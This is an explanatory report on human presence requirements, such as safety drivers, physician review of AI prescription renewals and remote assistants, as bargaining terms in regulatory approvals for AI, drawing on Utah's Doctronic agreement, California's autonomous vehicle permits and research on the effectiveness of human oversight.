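# Human Presence Requirements as a Bargaining Term in Approvals for Wider Use of AI

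## What is a human presence requirement, and what can it be exchanged for?

A human presence requirement is a condition of approval under which a person must be in, beside or in contact with an automated system, or must review its output. Regulators and companies attach these conditions to driverless cars, medical software, systems that make decisions about people, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. In October 2025, for example, Utah agreed that Doctronic, a company with an AI chatbot for health questions, could use the chatbot to renew prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the relevant rules against the company for twelve months, and Doctronic promised that a physician would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy.

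Utah calls this kind of contract a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily waives rules for an AI company in return for agreed safeguards and reporting. "Bargain" is a fair word here because the signed text, which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the office's power to "negotiate and grant" such relief and includes a safety protocol that Doctronic proposed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to doctors who wanted the programme suspended, instead describes each agreement as "a controlled test". An arrangement can be both, but a test ought to end when the data are in, while either side may reopen a bargain when its position improves. Where no record of negotiation exists, a cautious staged trial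 is at least as good a reading as a trade.

A regulator can offer only what is within its authority. Utah's contract, for example, leaves federal law in force, and patients keep their right to sue. Human presence can also be exchanged for things other than permission to operate. Some US bills would exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI, for instance in a healthcare document, if a person has reviewed the result. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of American legislation, Khan (2026) warns that even a cursory review can then become an "escape clause".

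### What an approval controls

The scope of an approval covers which tasks a system may do, where, at what hours, for which users and how many of them, and how much it may do without a person. Each of these can widen separately. Doctronic's contract sets narrow limits on tasks, allowing the chatbot to renew drugs on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a new prescription or handle controlled substances. For vehicles, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the limits the department can impose on a manufacturer when public safety requires it. Engineers call the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work its "operational design domain", and a permit usually allows operation only within it.

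A human presence requirement is separate from the degree of autonomy. Under the regulatory text of the California DMV (2026), a test car counts as autonomous if it can drive itself within its domain, whether or not a person is on board to monitor it. That person's presence is a condition of the permit. Removing the driver changes who deals with the software's mistakes, but the software itself may be exactly what it was the day before.

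A staged permit grants approval in steps, each with more scope or less human presence than the one before. California's begins with a safety operator, a trained person inside the vehicle who can take control. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a heavy truck must then log 500,000 test miles before driverless testing, and a million in total, half of them driverless, before deployment. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles before driverless testing. The operator guards against crashes and helps build the record on which the next step depends. Miles alone are a rather crude record because they don't show how often someone had to take over. California separately requires manufacturers to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

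### The forms of presence

What a person can prevent depends mostly on when they can act. A safety operator in the driver's seat can brake or steer to avoid a collision, but only within a few seconds and only if they are watching the road. Someone posted beside a machine often has fewer ways to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a factory robot with a stop button. The button can keep the arm from striking a worker, but it cannot make the robot do its job properly. It is also of little use on a machine that cannot stop safely.

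Remote presence covers two jobs. A remote driver steers the vehicle from elsewhere, while a remote assistant only advises it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, puts its staff in the second group. The company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. The truck developer Aurora, in a reply published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, wrote that its system follows a specialist's suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. Remote assistants can explain an odd road closure or help a stuck vehicle on its way, but they cannot prevent a collision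 that is two seconds away. Passengers are also least likely to notice this form of human presence. The senator's own report, also published by his office, describes the industry's reliance on remote work as "largely unknown to the public" before his 2026 investigation.

Another form of the requirement is approval of each act. This is what "human in the loop" strictly means, that a person must act before each output takes effect. Doctronic's physicians did this for the first patients, and could stop any bad renewal from reaching the pharmacy. The term describes only the order of the steps, not who does the thinking. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, described the arrangement in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work".

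With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) puts a person in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. This works tolerably for paperwork but not for cars. Mistakes in driving can kill, but driving is too fast for anyone to approve each turn of the wheel, so the safety operator is on the loop whatever the risk.

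A person who reviews a decision afterwards is too late, or nearly too late, to affect that case. In the second phase of Doctronic's contract, physicians check each of the next 1,000 patients' prescription renewals after the order has gone out. A reviewer who finds a mistake can still call the patient and get the fault corrected before it recurs, but the patient may already have taken the pills.

Sampling lowers the detection rate further. In the contract's last phase, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. If they review a share *s* of cases and spot a share *r* of the errors in them, the overall detection rate, meaning the share of the system's errors that the human overseer notices and corrects, is at most *s* × *r*. With a 10% sample and a reviewer who spots eight errors in ten, that is 8%. But if one fault spoils *n* cases, the chance that a random sample contains at least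 one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 92% for a 5% sample and 50 spoiled cases. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find systematic flaws, but it gives any particular patient little protection from them.

Last, the person may be available only on request or on appeal. The person can then reverse a decision, but only for someone who knows about it and has the energy to fight it. People also contest refusals, whereas a patient who receives a renewal that a careful doctor would have withheld usually has no reason to complain.

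### Being there, knowing enough, having time, having authority

In ordinary use, "human in the loop" conflates four things: that a person is present, knows enough to judge the output, has time to do so, and has the authority to stop the system. A condition can secure the first without the others. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. A client adviser was involved in every case and could override the category. But the advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

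Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer by four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly authority that works in practice. An overseer has only "pseudo-options" if the stop button is broken or the office routinely ignores objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it. Time pressure can undermine these conditions, though time is not itself one of them. Someone with a few seconds may not understand a warning, and someone with a split second may not reach the button.

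The everyday list leaves out self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on the task, which any normal person can lose if the job is dull enough. Having fitting intentions means wanting to catch the error, and an overseer who must file a report after each override may come to want this less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds that job design can make the right intentions more likely.

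All four describe the overseer's situation. The EDPS instead defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The difference matters in practice because a well-informed, unhurried and willing reviewer might still miss subtle errors, and nobody would know without counting them. It seems best to require both, and to call oversight effective when a person with the information, time, skill and authority to catch errors does catch them, at a measured rate. A nominal condition is a presence requirement that a company meets on paper but that rarely changes an outcome.

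Judging whether human review works requires the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer reaches the same decision as the system, is the easiest figure for companies to collect, and Doctronic must include it in its monthly reports to Utah. Suppose a system handles 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong. A physician who catches all 20 errors and approves the rest has a 98% agreement rate, but so does one who misses all 20 and wrongly rejects 20 good renewals. Calculating the detection rate takes more work because someone must independently establish which renewals were wrong.

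Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a system that usually performs well, because people's attention drifts to other work.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the version of July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border work. The article covers overseers' knowledge and authority well, but it doesn't specify how much time they should have, although it is hard to see how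 anyone could "duly monitor" a system without enough time.

### How the legal wording varies

American legislators have no standard wording for the requirement. Khan found bills that forbid "solely relying" on AI, bills that make a human the "final" decision-maker, and bills that call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". Some don't specify whether the person decides from the start or becomes involved only on appeal. Depending on the wording, a company could need a person to give a full second opinion or only to glance at the AI's decision.

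The least demanding laws require little more than a human's presence. Virginia's 2025 statute on criminal justice decisions requires "human involvement", and Kentucky's law for public bodies makes human review depend on the level of risk or the use. Two California bills would also require that the human have authority or knowledge. SB 1011 covers critical infrastructure and would guarantee that workers can overrule the AI, with "unimpeded authority" to do so. Its earlier text also barred performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations, which would have directly addressed the problem in the Polish job centres. Under SB 947, a human reviewer would have to compile independent evidence about a worker before an employer acts on an algorithm's advice to fire or promote them. None of the measures Khan describes sets a minimum time per case.

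A few legislatures refuse this exchange and reserve the task for people. An Illinois bill would bar AI from nursing assessments, care plans and triage, among other tasks. Washington and Texas chose differently on algorithmic denials of healthcare benefits. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, so an insurer can keep its software if it pays for the physician. Texas prohibited the use of algorithms for these denials in 2025, and on Khan's reading of the statute, no amount of review would make such a denial lawful.

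## Why would regulators and developers both accept a person's presence as the price of permission?

Washington's rule on denied healthcare benefits gives nearly every party something it wants. Insurers keep their software, physicians keep the work, and legislators can tell patients that a doctor made the decision. These advantages don't depend on how many wrong denials the physicians catch. The rule may also protect patients very well, but its appeal to so many parties is weak evidence of that.

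### What each side gets

Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, says officials try to avoid making mistakes, spending heavily on enforcement and annoying legislators. Simple, uniform rules help with the first two. An inspector can check the rule "A person must be in the driver's seat" by looking through the window. The rule also gives officials a precaution to point to if something goes wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes this as a "stand-in" role, in which the person serves as proof that somebody did something about the risks of automation. Crootof and her colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop play this role. Regulators can also get more tangible benefits, such as a fallback if the machine breaks down and someone who sees how it behaves in ordinary use.

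A developer that accepts this condition can start earning money and collecting data before its software is good enough to run alone, and sometimes it avoids rules that would cost more to follow. It also gains someone to share the blame. Crootof and colleagues note that American judges regularly attribute accidents involving robots to the human in the loop, which gives designers a reason to include one even if that person can do very little. By contrast, the developer of the diagnostic system IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance because the system works without a clinician's judgement.

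Requiring a person's presence helps unions and professions keep jobs and standing. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role and suggest it helps explain why the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented" rather than "artificial" intelligence. People who want to protect a job usually argue that the people doing it catch errors. They may be right, but a rule that saves doctors' jobs could still harm patients if the doctors add more mistakes than they remove.

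The public wants the reassurance that a person's presence provides. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey on how much human control people thought necessary in decisions such as bank loans and insurance premiums. In the second wave, only 7% would leave the decision to AI alone, and the share who wanted no AI at all had risen from 18% to 26%. Most wanted a mixture of human and AI decision-making, presumably with a person who does the job properly.

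People want more from a human decision-maker than error correction. A defendant may reasonably feel that a judge owes them an explanation, or that a sentence calculated by a machine treats them as an object. For these reasons, a person's presence can have value even if it changes no outcome. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, that the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision, and a silent reviewer in a back office does not meet it.

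### A model of the trade

Suppose a system handles *N* cases and gets each one wrong with probability *p*. The overseer's detection rate is *d*, and each error that nobody catches causes a loss *L*. The expected harm is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Requiring a person's presence costs the developer *c* dollars per case. It gives the regulator reassurance worth *r* dollars, the political value of being able to say that a person is there.

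In an invented example, a system handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each uncaught error causes a $2,000 loss. The developer earns $10 a case before paying any reviewers, and users gain $10 a case before losses from errors. The regulator weighs users' gains against the harm, and values the reassurance of having a person review every case at $1.2 million.

| | No reviewer | Cursory reviewer | Careful reviewer |
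|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per case (*c*) | $0 | $2 | $5 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm | $2.0m | $2.0m | $0.4m |
| Users' gain minus harm | −$1.0m | −$1.0m | +$0.6m |
| Regulator's total, with reassurance | −$1.0m | +$0.2m | +$1.8m |
| Developer's profit if approved | $1.0m | $0.8m | $0.5m |

Without a reviewer, the regulator refuses permission and the developer earns nothing. With a cursory reviewer, both gain, although the harm is the same as with no reviewer. Even counting the developer's profit, the service leaves everyone worse off by a combined $200,000. The regulator and developer still make the trade because *r* is the same whether *d* is 0 or 0.8.

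Even so, nominal conditions are avoidable. A regulator who could see *d* would insist on the careful reviewer, whom the developer can afford. The condition becomes nominal when the regulator sees only that a reviewer exists, because the developer then saves $300,000 by hiring the cheaper one.

A reviewer is worth their wages when *d* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. At these figures the $2 reviewer would have to catch 10% of the errors, and the $5 reviewer 25%. The calculation resembles the Learned Hand formula, a negligence test used by American courts, under which a party is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies that formula to AI and complains that current laws require people to be present without making sure that they can oversee anything. His example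 is a tool that finds tumours from pixel patterns that no clinician can see. For those tumours *d* stays near zero however much the hospital spends on reviewers.

The model leaves out the errors that people add. A reviewer may overrule correct decisions, so requiring a person's presence can make outcomes worse.

### Why reassurance can outlast poor results

It may seem odd that *r* is so independent of *d*, since we would expect people to lose faith in a safeguard that doesn't work. The political scientist Murray Edelman studied this puzzle in business regulation. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes an interest in resources, such as lower prices, from an interest in symbolic reassurance that a threat is under control. A policy can satisfy the second interest while doing little for the first.

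*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) gives the example of American utility commissions. Customers would protest if a private electricity company raised its rates whenever it liked, but they accepted the same increases once a state commission had approved them. Economists had found for decades that these commissions did very little to keep prices down. Edelman argued that the commissions survived because few customers could tell which price ceilings protected them, and people who are anxious and unsure are eager to believe that someone is looking after them. He did not think officials had to be lying, and he thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

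He acknowledged that his argument has a limit, because people who ask for a traffic light know whether they got one. If he is right, reassurance should wear off faster when failures are visible, as in a car crash, than when a reviewer approves a wrong decision that nobody discovers.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and policy documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required. From his own reading of the research, he concluded that people mostly could not, and that such policies therefore legitimise bad algorithms by giving officials and the public a "false sense of security".

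Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, so it required a list of warnings with it. Green objects that judges are then told both that the score is informative and that it may be biased, with no way of telling which applies to a particular defendant. If the score was not good enough to use without a judge, the court needed some evidence that judges correct its faults, and Green finds hardly any.

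That seems logically right, but whether the sense of security is false depends on how often overseers catch the errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes, and he leaves open how far oversight could improve. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt the system, but he would not ban algorithms or abandon human review.

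Regulators can also end up with an ineffective overseer by assigning tasks that people are generally better at without checking whether people can do those tasks in the circumstances. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Software is good at following a curve in the road and people are good at improvising, so it seems sensible for the driver to take over when there is strange debris ahead. But the driver may have been daydreaming for an hour, and a person who improvises well with a minute to think does it badly in half a second. Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash.

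They complain that lawmakers seldom say what the person in the loop is for. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone there to explain a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it, and someone there to take the blame only has to be present. The three do not argue against having people in the loop, and they disagree about how useful people are there.

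### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this last function its best-known name, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

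One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. That error was fatal, but two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and neither of the two flying could feel through the controls what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

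Elish traces part of this to certification. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover problems with the handover, so when one occurs, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. A permit that requires a safety operator could have the same effect. Elish raises the same worry about the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, after which the safety operator faced prosecution.

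The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident with an operator at the scene. She is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, although she expects perceptions to influence liability.

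In the model, the developer's choice of reviewer depends on who takes the blame for uncaught errors. If the developer had to pay for every uncaught error, the cursory reviewer would cost it $2.2 million in wages and damages and the careful one $0.9 million, so it would choose the careful one without prompting. If the reviewer takes all the blame, the developer pays only wages, which are $200,000 for the cursory reviewer and $500,000 for the careful one, so it prefers the cursory one.

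It can also keep *r* high after a failure, because people who blame the operator have no reason to doubt the rule. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief said that the software hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that shifting responsibility from leaders to front-line staff in this way would be harmful even if the staff caught errors reliably.

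### Alliances of principle and profit

So far the bargain has had two sides, but a rule usually needs wider support to pass and to last. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle's 1999 restatement of his theory, takes its title from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures shut down their legal competition. Yandle argues that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, one supplying the public argument and the other much of the political money.

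He added that the commercial partner cares most about the details. The 1977 Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. The requirement pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of high-sulphur coal, who would have lost customers if power stations could have cut pollution by switching to cleaner coal instead. A limit on emissions would have served the environmental aim more directly.

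A human presence requirement seems similar to the scrubber requirement. It specifies a component, the person, whereas a performance standard would specify how many errors may get through. On Yandle's theory, groups with an income at stake should prefer to require the component. These groups might include a union that backs a state bill to keep operators in trucks, or an established developer that can afford reviewers when its smaller rivals can't. Victims' families and patient groups would make the moral case for it.

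The theory is a little too easy to apply. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with experience in government, calls the pattern universal, and Yandle wrote that once you know the theory, such alliances "are everywhere". If so, finding an alliance behind a particular rule is little help in judging whether the rule is any good. Scrubbers do remove sulphur, for example, and a truck driver whose union lobbied for the job may still brake in time.

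### The case for a staged trial

A more charitable explanation is that nobody knows *p* for a new system until it is in real use. Trials on closed tracks or old records help, but they miss situations nobody thought to include. A ban produces no evidence, and unrestricted release exposes the whole public to an unknown risk. The sensible course is to start small, keep a person present, count the errors, and relax the conditions as the record improves.

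In the example above, a first stage of 250 cases has an expected harm of $5,000 even if the reviewer catches nothing, compared with $2 million for the full 100,000. If the reviewer is competent, those cases also help estimate the error rate, *p*. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases pass without an error, *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is 1.2% for 250 cases, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's contract with Doctronic, and 0.1% for 3,000 cases.

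On this view, several things that look suspicious have innocent explanations. Regulators negotiate with developers because developers know the system best. The thresholds are round numbers because no one can calculate the right ones in advance. A reviewer may almost always agree with the machine because the machine is usually right. Reassuring the public also has a legitimate use, since a frightened public might not allow a trial. Two of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list fit this view. The person can serve as a backstop when the system breaks down, or as "friction" that slows the adoption of a technology while people find out what it does.

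This argument describes well what a careful regulator would do, but it justifies only temporary presence. How much the regulator learns also depends on the reviewer's detection rate, as does the protection the reviewer provides. At a detection rate of *d*, the 95% bound on the error rate becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If the reviewer notices one error in ten, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a true error rate of 12%. An inattentive reviewer therefore makes a bad system look safe, and the regulator may widen the system's scope because of that record.

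Good results in a small trial may not carry over to a large service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that case-by-case approval is the strongest form of human control but turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. For example, a physician who carefully reads 20 prescription renewals a day may start skimming them if the number rises to 400.

### Four tests

Since a trade in reassurance and a staged trial can begin with the same permit, the difference has to show in the terms and in what happens later. Four questions help:

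1. Does the approval tie the person's removal to measured performance?
2. Does anyone measure the detection rate?
3. Do the numbers move with evidence or with lobbying?
4. Can the person affect the hazard that caused the concern?

Requiring a person's presence is a trial only if some result would end the requirement, such as errors falling below a stated rate. A requirement that is permanent, or that expires on a fixed date whatever has happened, does not meet that test. California's mileage thresholds fall somewhere in between, because mileage is a crude record of performance. A regulator can still honestly require a person permanently if the aim is to give people a human judge, but it should then defend the requirement on that ground and not as a safety measure.

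Measuring the detection rate is the most direct check, and it is close to what Green asks agencies to do before they adopt an algorithm. The agreement rate is not a substitute. A regulator who has never asked for the detection rate may be acting in good faith but cannot know whether the condition works.

Lobbying and evidence are harder to separate, because lobbyists bring evidence and some of it is sound. Details such as a staffing ratio, a mileage threshold or an expiry date can help, since Yandle expects the commercial interest to show there. If one of these changes after a safety report, and the regulator explains how the report led to the new figure, that supports the staged reading. If it changes after a hearing full of interested parties, with no new data, a bargain is more likely. If it never changes, however much data comes in, that suggests nobody is learning from the data.

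Whether the person can affect the hazard is the easiest thing to check, often just by thinking it through before the approval. A remote assistant does not help with sudden collisions, nor does a clinician's signature help if the fear is that a tool reports tumours no clinician can see. In such cases *d* is close to zero by design. The person might still be useful for recording what the machine did, so failing this check counts more against a claim that their presence protects people than against a claim that it helps people learn about the machine.

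## How do driverless vehicle permits exchange safety drivers for wider service?

Unlike a remote assistant, a safety driver can prevent a crash, and California's permit rules are largely about when a company may operate without one. A robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it.

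| Permit | What the company must show | Who may be absent | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Controlled trials, cover for $5 million in damages, trained drivers | Nobody | Tests on public roads, no fares |
| DMV driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | The driver | Tests with an empty driver's seat, no fares |
| DMV driverless deployment | A further 50,000 miles without a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | The driver | Commercial use |
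| CPUC pilot | A DMV testing permit and experience on California roads | The driver, in the driverless version | Passengers, but no fares or shared rides |
| CPUC deployment | A DMV deployment permit and, for driverless service, a passenger safety plan | The driver, in the driverless version | Fares and shared rides |

### The DMV's permits

Every company starts with a driver in every car. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the testing rules of April 2026, a company must first try its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The test driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once. Drivers need three years with a valid licence, almost no traffic violations in that time and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.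 The company must teach them the system's limits and how to recover from dangerous situations. These requirements help to establish that someone is a good driver, but they can't establish that the person will still be watching the road in the fifth hour of an uneventful shift.

In return for keeping a safety driver in the car, the company may test anywhere in the state. If it removes the driver, the test car must stay within its operational design domain.

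Before a company can test driverless cars, it must complete 50,000 supervised miles across the whole domain where it wants to run them. It must also submit a year's safety data and have a communication link to the cars, with staff who answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

If the company later wants to widen the domain for driverless testing, it must first log 25,000 miles with a safety driver at the wheel before it may apply. A draft of the rules appeared to let truck developers count driverless miles towards this total, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes that as a mistake, because the manufacturer "must first demonstrate testing with a safety driver". This is probably the best evidence that California is running a staged trial, because the driver must return when the conditions are new, even if the company has a long record elsewhere.

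The California DMV's companion rules, the *Order to Adopt*, require a light vehicle that needs no driver to complete 50,000 miles on a driverless testing permit before deployment, the DMV's term for commercial use. These miles are in addition to the earlier 50,000 and don't require anyone aboard.

These mileage rules set a minimum distance but no maximum number of failures. The DMV's staff judge the record and the safety case as a whole, and can consult outside experts. Removing the driver therefore depends on how officials judge performance, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

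### Heavy vehicles

Until April 2026, California did not allow autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads. A truck developer must now complete a million test miles before it can haul freight commercially, and the California DMV requires a person in the driver's seat for only the first 500,000.

Up to 400,000 of the miles with a safety driver may come from other states, if the conditions are comparable and the developer files the reports that California requires. A company already running trucks in Texas might need only 100,000 of these miles in California, which ten trucks driving 500 miles a day each would finish in 20 days. To widen its driverless testing later, the company needs 250,000 miles with a safety driver, of which 200,000 may come from out of state.

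The scope is narrower for trucks than for cars. Trucks must keep to specified routes, and they may use roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. The rules exclude household moves, oversize loads and bulk liquids. Test drivers and remote drivers of heavy vehicles must obey the same limits on working hours as other truckers.

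The California DMV took comments in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026 and lists what it changed as a result. Truck developers no longer have to submit every route, and companies don't have to report each material change to a safety case within ten days or explain the causes of each hard-braking event. The department kept the restriction on slow roads, citing homes and schools. This is a documented negotiation over conditions. But the DMV gives safety reasons for requiring supervised miles, and it would be a stretch to call them a concession won through bargaining.

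One change affects the remote staff who replace the safety driver. The DMV had proposed that every remote assistant hold an individual permit. Companies objected that assistants don't drive, and the DMV agreed, adding that high staff turnover would make permits a burden. Remote drivers still need a permit and a driving record much like a test driver's, while remote assistants need a valid licence and training. The rule sets no staffing ratio, but the company tells the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have on duty. SB 1246, a bill before the legislature in 2026, would have regulated staffing more strictly.

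The Teamsters, the union that represents many truckers, opposed the rules. ABC7 News' *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* quotes its California branch calling them "reckless" and threatening to go to court. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the DMV had announced its draft truck rules one day after legislators passed a union-backed bill to keep a human operator in each truck. The union didn't accept the supervised miles as a concession, though the dates might suggest they were meant as one.

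### What supervised miles can show

Suppose that a truck's software, left alone, would crash at a rate of *λ* per mile, and that the driver prevents a share *d* of those crashes. The supervised truck then crashes at a rate of *λ* × (1 − *d*). If it covers *n* miles without a crash, the same rule of thumb as for prescription renewals gives, with 95% confidence,

*λ* < 3 / (*n* × (1 − *d*))

If the safety driver prevents no crashes, 500,000 miles without a crash mean that the software alone would crash less than about once in 167,000 miles. If the driver prevents nine crashes in ten, the same record is compatible with the software alone crashing once every 17,000 miles. A better driver therefore makes the road safer during the test but makes a clean crash record less informative about the software. While an inattentive prescription reviewer hides errors by missing them, an attentive driver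 can hide them by preventing crashes, unless somebody counts how often the driver has to step in.

Driverless miles don't have this problem, but there are too few of them to estimate the death rate well. The US has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a developer would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its trucks do no worse. Half a million miles of testing is still worthwhile because it can expose common faults, but rare ones will mostly turn up after deployment.

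The record of interventions is therefore important, and the 2026 rules changed it. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning each time autonomous mode was switched off during testing. They now report a takeover only if it responds to a failure that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV says the old counts included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. It also says the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding them.

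Both the industry and the department had a point, since a company could lower its count of disengagements by choosing easy roads or telling drivers to hold off on taking control, so comparisons between companies meant little. But the new measure may miss the errors that matter most here. Suppose a truck's sensors and computers are working, but it misjudges a merging motorcycle and the driver brakes. Whether the company has to report this seems to depend on whether a bad decision counts as a "malfunction or degradation". Reports of hard braking in autonomous mode will catch some cases in which the truck reacted late, but they help less when it never reacted.

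Neither measure gives the share of errors that the driver catches, because nobody reports errors that the driver missed and that caused no harm.

### The passenger permits

The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter carriers, the category that covers hired cars with drivers. It created pilot programmes in 2018 and deployment programmes in 2020, each with separate versions for cars with and without a driver. The exchange was unusually visible in Waymo's case. According to a CPUC resolution, the permits Waymo held while seeking driverless deployment allowed it to charge for rides with a driver aboard but required driverless rides to be free.

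To charge for driverless rides, a company files a passenger safety plan, CPUC staff review it, and the commissioners vote. Later expansions need only staff approval. Few companies have come this far. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), a bill analysis for legislators, reported that three companies had DMV deployment permits and one had commercial deployment under the CPUC. Nuro, a developer working with Uber, was one of five companies by 2026 with both a DMV driverless testing permit and a CPUC pilot permit for cars with drivers, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

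Waymo's permitted service area has grown quickly. The CPUC (2026) approved another expansion on 14 August, less than seven months after the company applied. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank that favours light regulation, reports that this added 12 counties for a total of 18. In Sacramento, one of the new markets, Waymo had been testing for months with a human driver, as the rules required. The article also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. Because the study compares the cars with ordinary drivers, it doesn't show how much Waymo's safety drivers had contributed during testing, but it is good evidence that the company could manage without them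 in the four cities studied. That evidence may not extend to fog on rural roads, which the new permit also covers.

In September 2026 a commissioner proposed further changes in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which would let driverless pilot programs serve airports for the first time if the full commission approved it. Using drivers would let a company start sooner. It could begin as soon as it filed the airport's written permission, while a company running a driverless pilot would also have to explain how it would deal with the risks to passengers there and then wait for staff approval.

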